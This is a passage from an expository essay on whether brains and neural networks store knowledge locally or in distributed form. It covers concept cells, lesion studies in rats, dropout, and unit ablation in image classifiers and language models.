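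Their second argument is that most things we recognise are not as clearly defined as a person's grandmother, so it is unclear what a single cell would stand for. Bowers had presumably never seen that morning's slice of toast before, so he could not have had a cell for it. A cell for toast in general would not distinguish white bread from brown, and adding a cell for each kind would still miss finer distinctions. If the brain instead kept a cell for every slice ever eaten, recognising a new one would draw on many of those cells together, so the representation would no longer be local.

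This argument is persuasive for categories such as toast and tulips, but it is weaker against the possibility that the brain uses dedicated cells for a limited number of important individuals and distributed patterns for everything else. Bowers's critics would still want a fair test to show that such dedicated cells exist.

Plaut and McClelland also accuse Bowers of confusing patterns of activity with the knowledge stored in connections. The reading model has a unit for each word, and after the unit for "time" is removed, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word. Such a loss would be evidence of local knowledge, but recordings of selective activity are not, because distributed knowledge can produce selective activity too.

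Nobody has tested concept cells by silencing every cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston and checking whether the patient forgets her and no one else. If each of those cells also responds to dozens of other things, the patient should have some trouble remembering many of those things too.

Roy goes further than Bowers and claims that the brain uses local codes widely. His test is whether a single cell's activity has a meaning by itself. In his main example, Cerf and colleagues (2010) found four neurons in each patient that preferred different pictures, then let the neurons control a blend of two of those pictures on a screen. Patients brought the target picture fully into view in 596 of 864 trials by concentrating on it. But the computer only had to distinguish between two known pictures, so a neuron that also responded to a hundred things not on the screen would have worked equally well.

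Part of the dispute is about what Plaut and McClelland's approach predicts. Bowers took it to claim that many units are active for every item and that each unit responds to unrelated things. Plaut and McClelland say that it never made this prediction and that a network learns whatever its task requires. Tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs favour widespread activity, while arbitrary tasks, such as recognising faces, favour sparse activity, which reduces interference. Their approach is therefore compatible with concept cells, but it is also harder for any single recording to count against it.

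### Comparing brains with networks

All of these brain experiments removed far more than one neuron. Even the smallest of Lashley and Wiley's lesions, at 1.3% of the cortex, must have destroyed hundreds of thousands, so the results don't show what happens when a network loses one unit. They are more comparable to the results of removing large random shares of a network, which also showed a smooth average decline. In brains, as in networks, that smooth average was a poor guide to how the knowledge was arranged, because local memories for several senses would have produced one too.

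The best-supported parallel between brains and artificial networks is that both can tolerate random loss of units while depending on a small group with a particular role. Han and colleagues abolished a memory by killing selected neurons, while killing about as many random ones had no such effect. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar contrast in an image classifier between deleting the units most important to a class and deleting random ones. However, Zhou and colleagues found their units in a trained network, while Han and colleagues influenced which cells the memory would use.

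Recovery is much harder to compare, because an animal goes on learning after a lesion, whereas self-repair in a language model involves no retraining. Lashley and Wiley's rats had up to about 50 days of training after surgery, spread over two mazes, and even a test of memory gives a rat some practice. Good performance weeks after a lesion may therefore reflect new learning rather than surviving knowledge. The closest match among the network experiments is the retraining of damaged image classifiers, and it would be a mistake to treat an animal's recovery as evidence of self-repair. The damaged reading networks allow a fairer comparison in this respect, because researchers tested them both with and without retraining.

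Brains also learn under harsher conditions than most networks do. Neurons fire unreliably, and some die over a lifetime, so a memory that depended on any one of them would be fragile. Dropout imposes similar conditions on a network during training, but the evidence is mixed on whether such noise spreads knowledge more widely. Dropout reduced the damage caused by removing one unit from the scene classifier, yet very strong dropout increased the number of local codes in the small networks of Gale and colleagues. No experiment described here varied the noise in an animal's brain while it learned. Plaut and McClelland note other differences between brains and their models. For example, brains have separate populations of excitatory and inhibitory cells, and the models send error signals backwards along the same connections that carry activity forwards. They intended their models to explain behaviour,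 not the responses of individual neurons.

A concept can activate a small fraction of neurons without depending on only a few cells. By the estimate above, a concept activates only 0.2% of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, but that is still 2 million cells. Because each concept has so many cells, nearly every concept would lose almost exactly 10% of them if a random 10% of the region died. In a network that used five neurons for each concept, the same damage would also take 10% of a concept's neurons on average, but chance would determine which concepts were affected. About 59% would lose no neurons, and the other 41% would lose at least one of their five.

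For this reason, concept cells are weak support for the idea that a brain has anything like an entity cell. Concept cells and entity cells both respond to one person under several names or in several forms. But researchers have changed a language model's answers about Barack Obama by interfering with a single neuron, and they have no comparable result for a person's memory of anyone.
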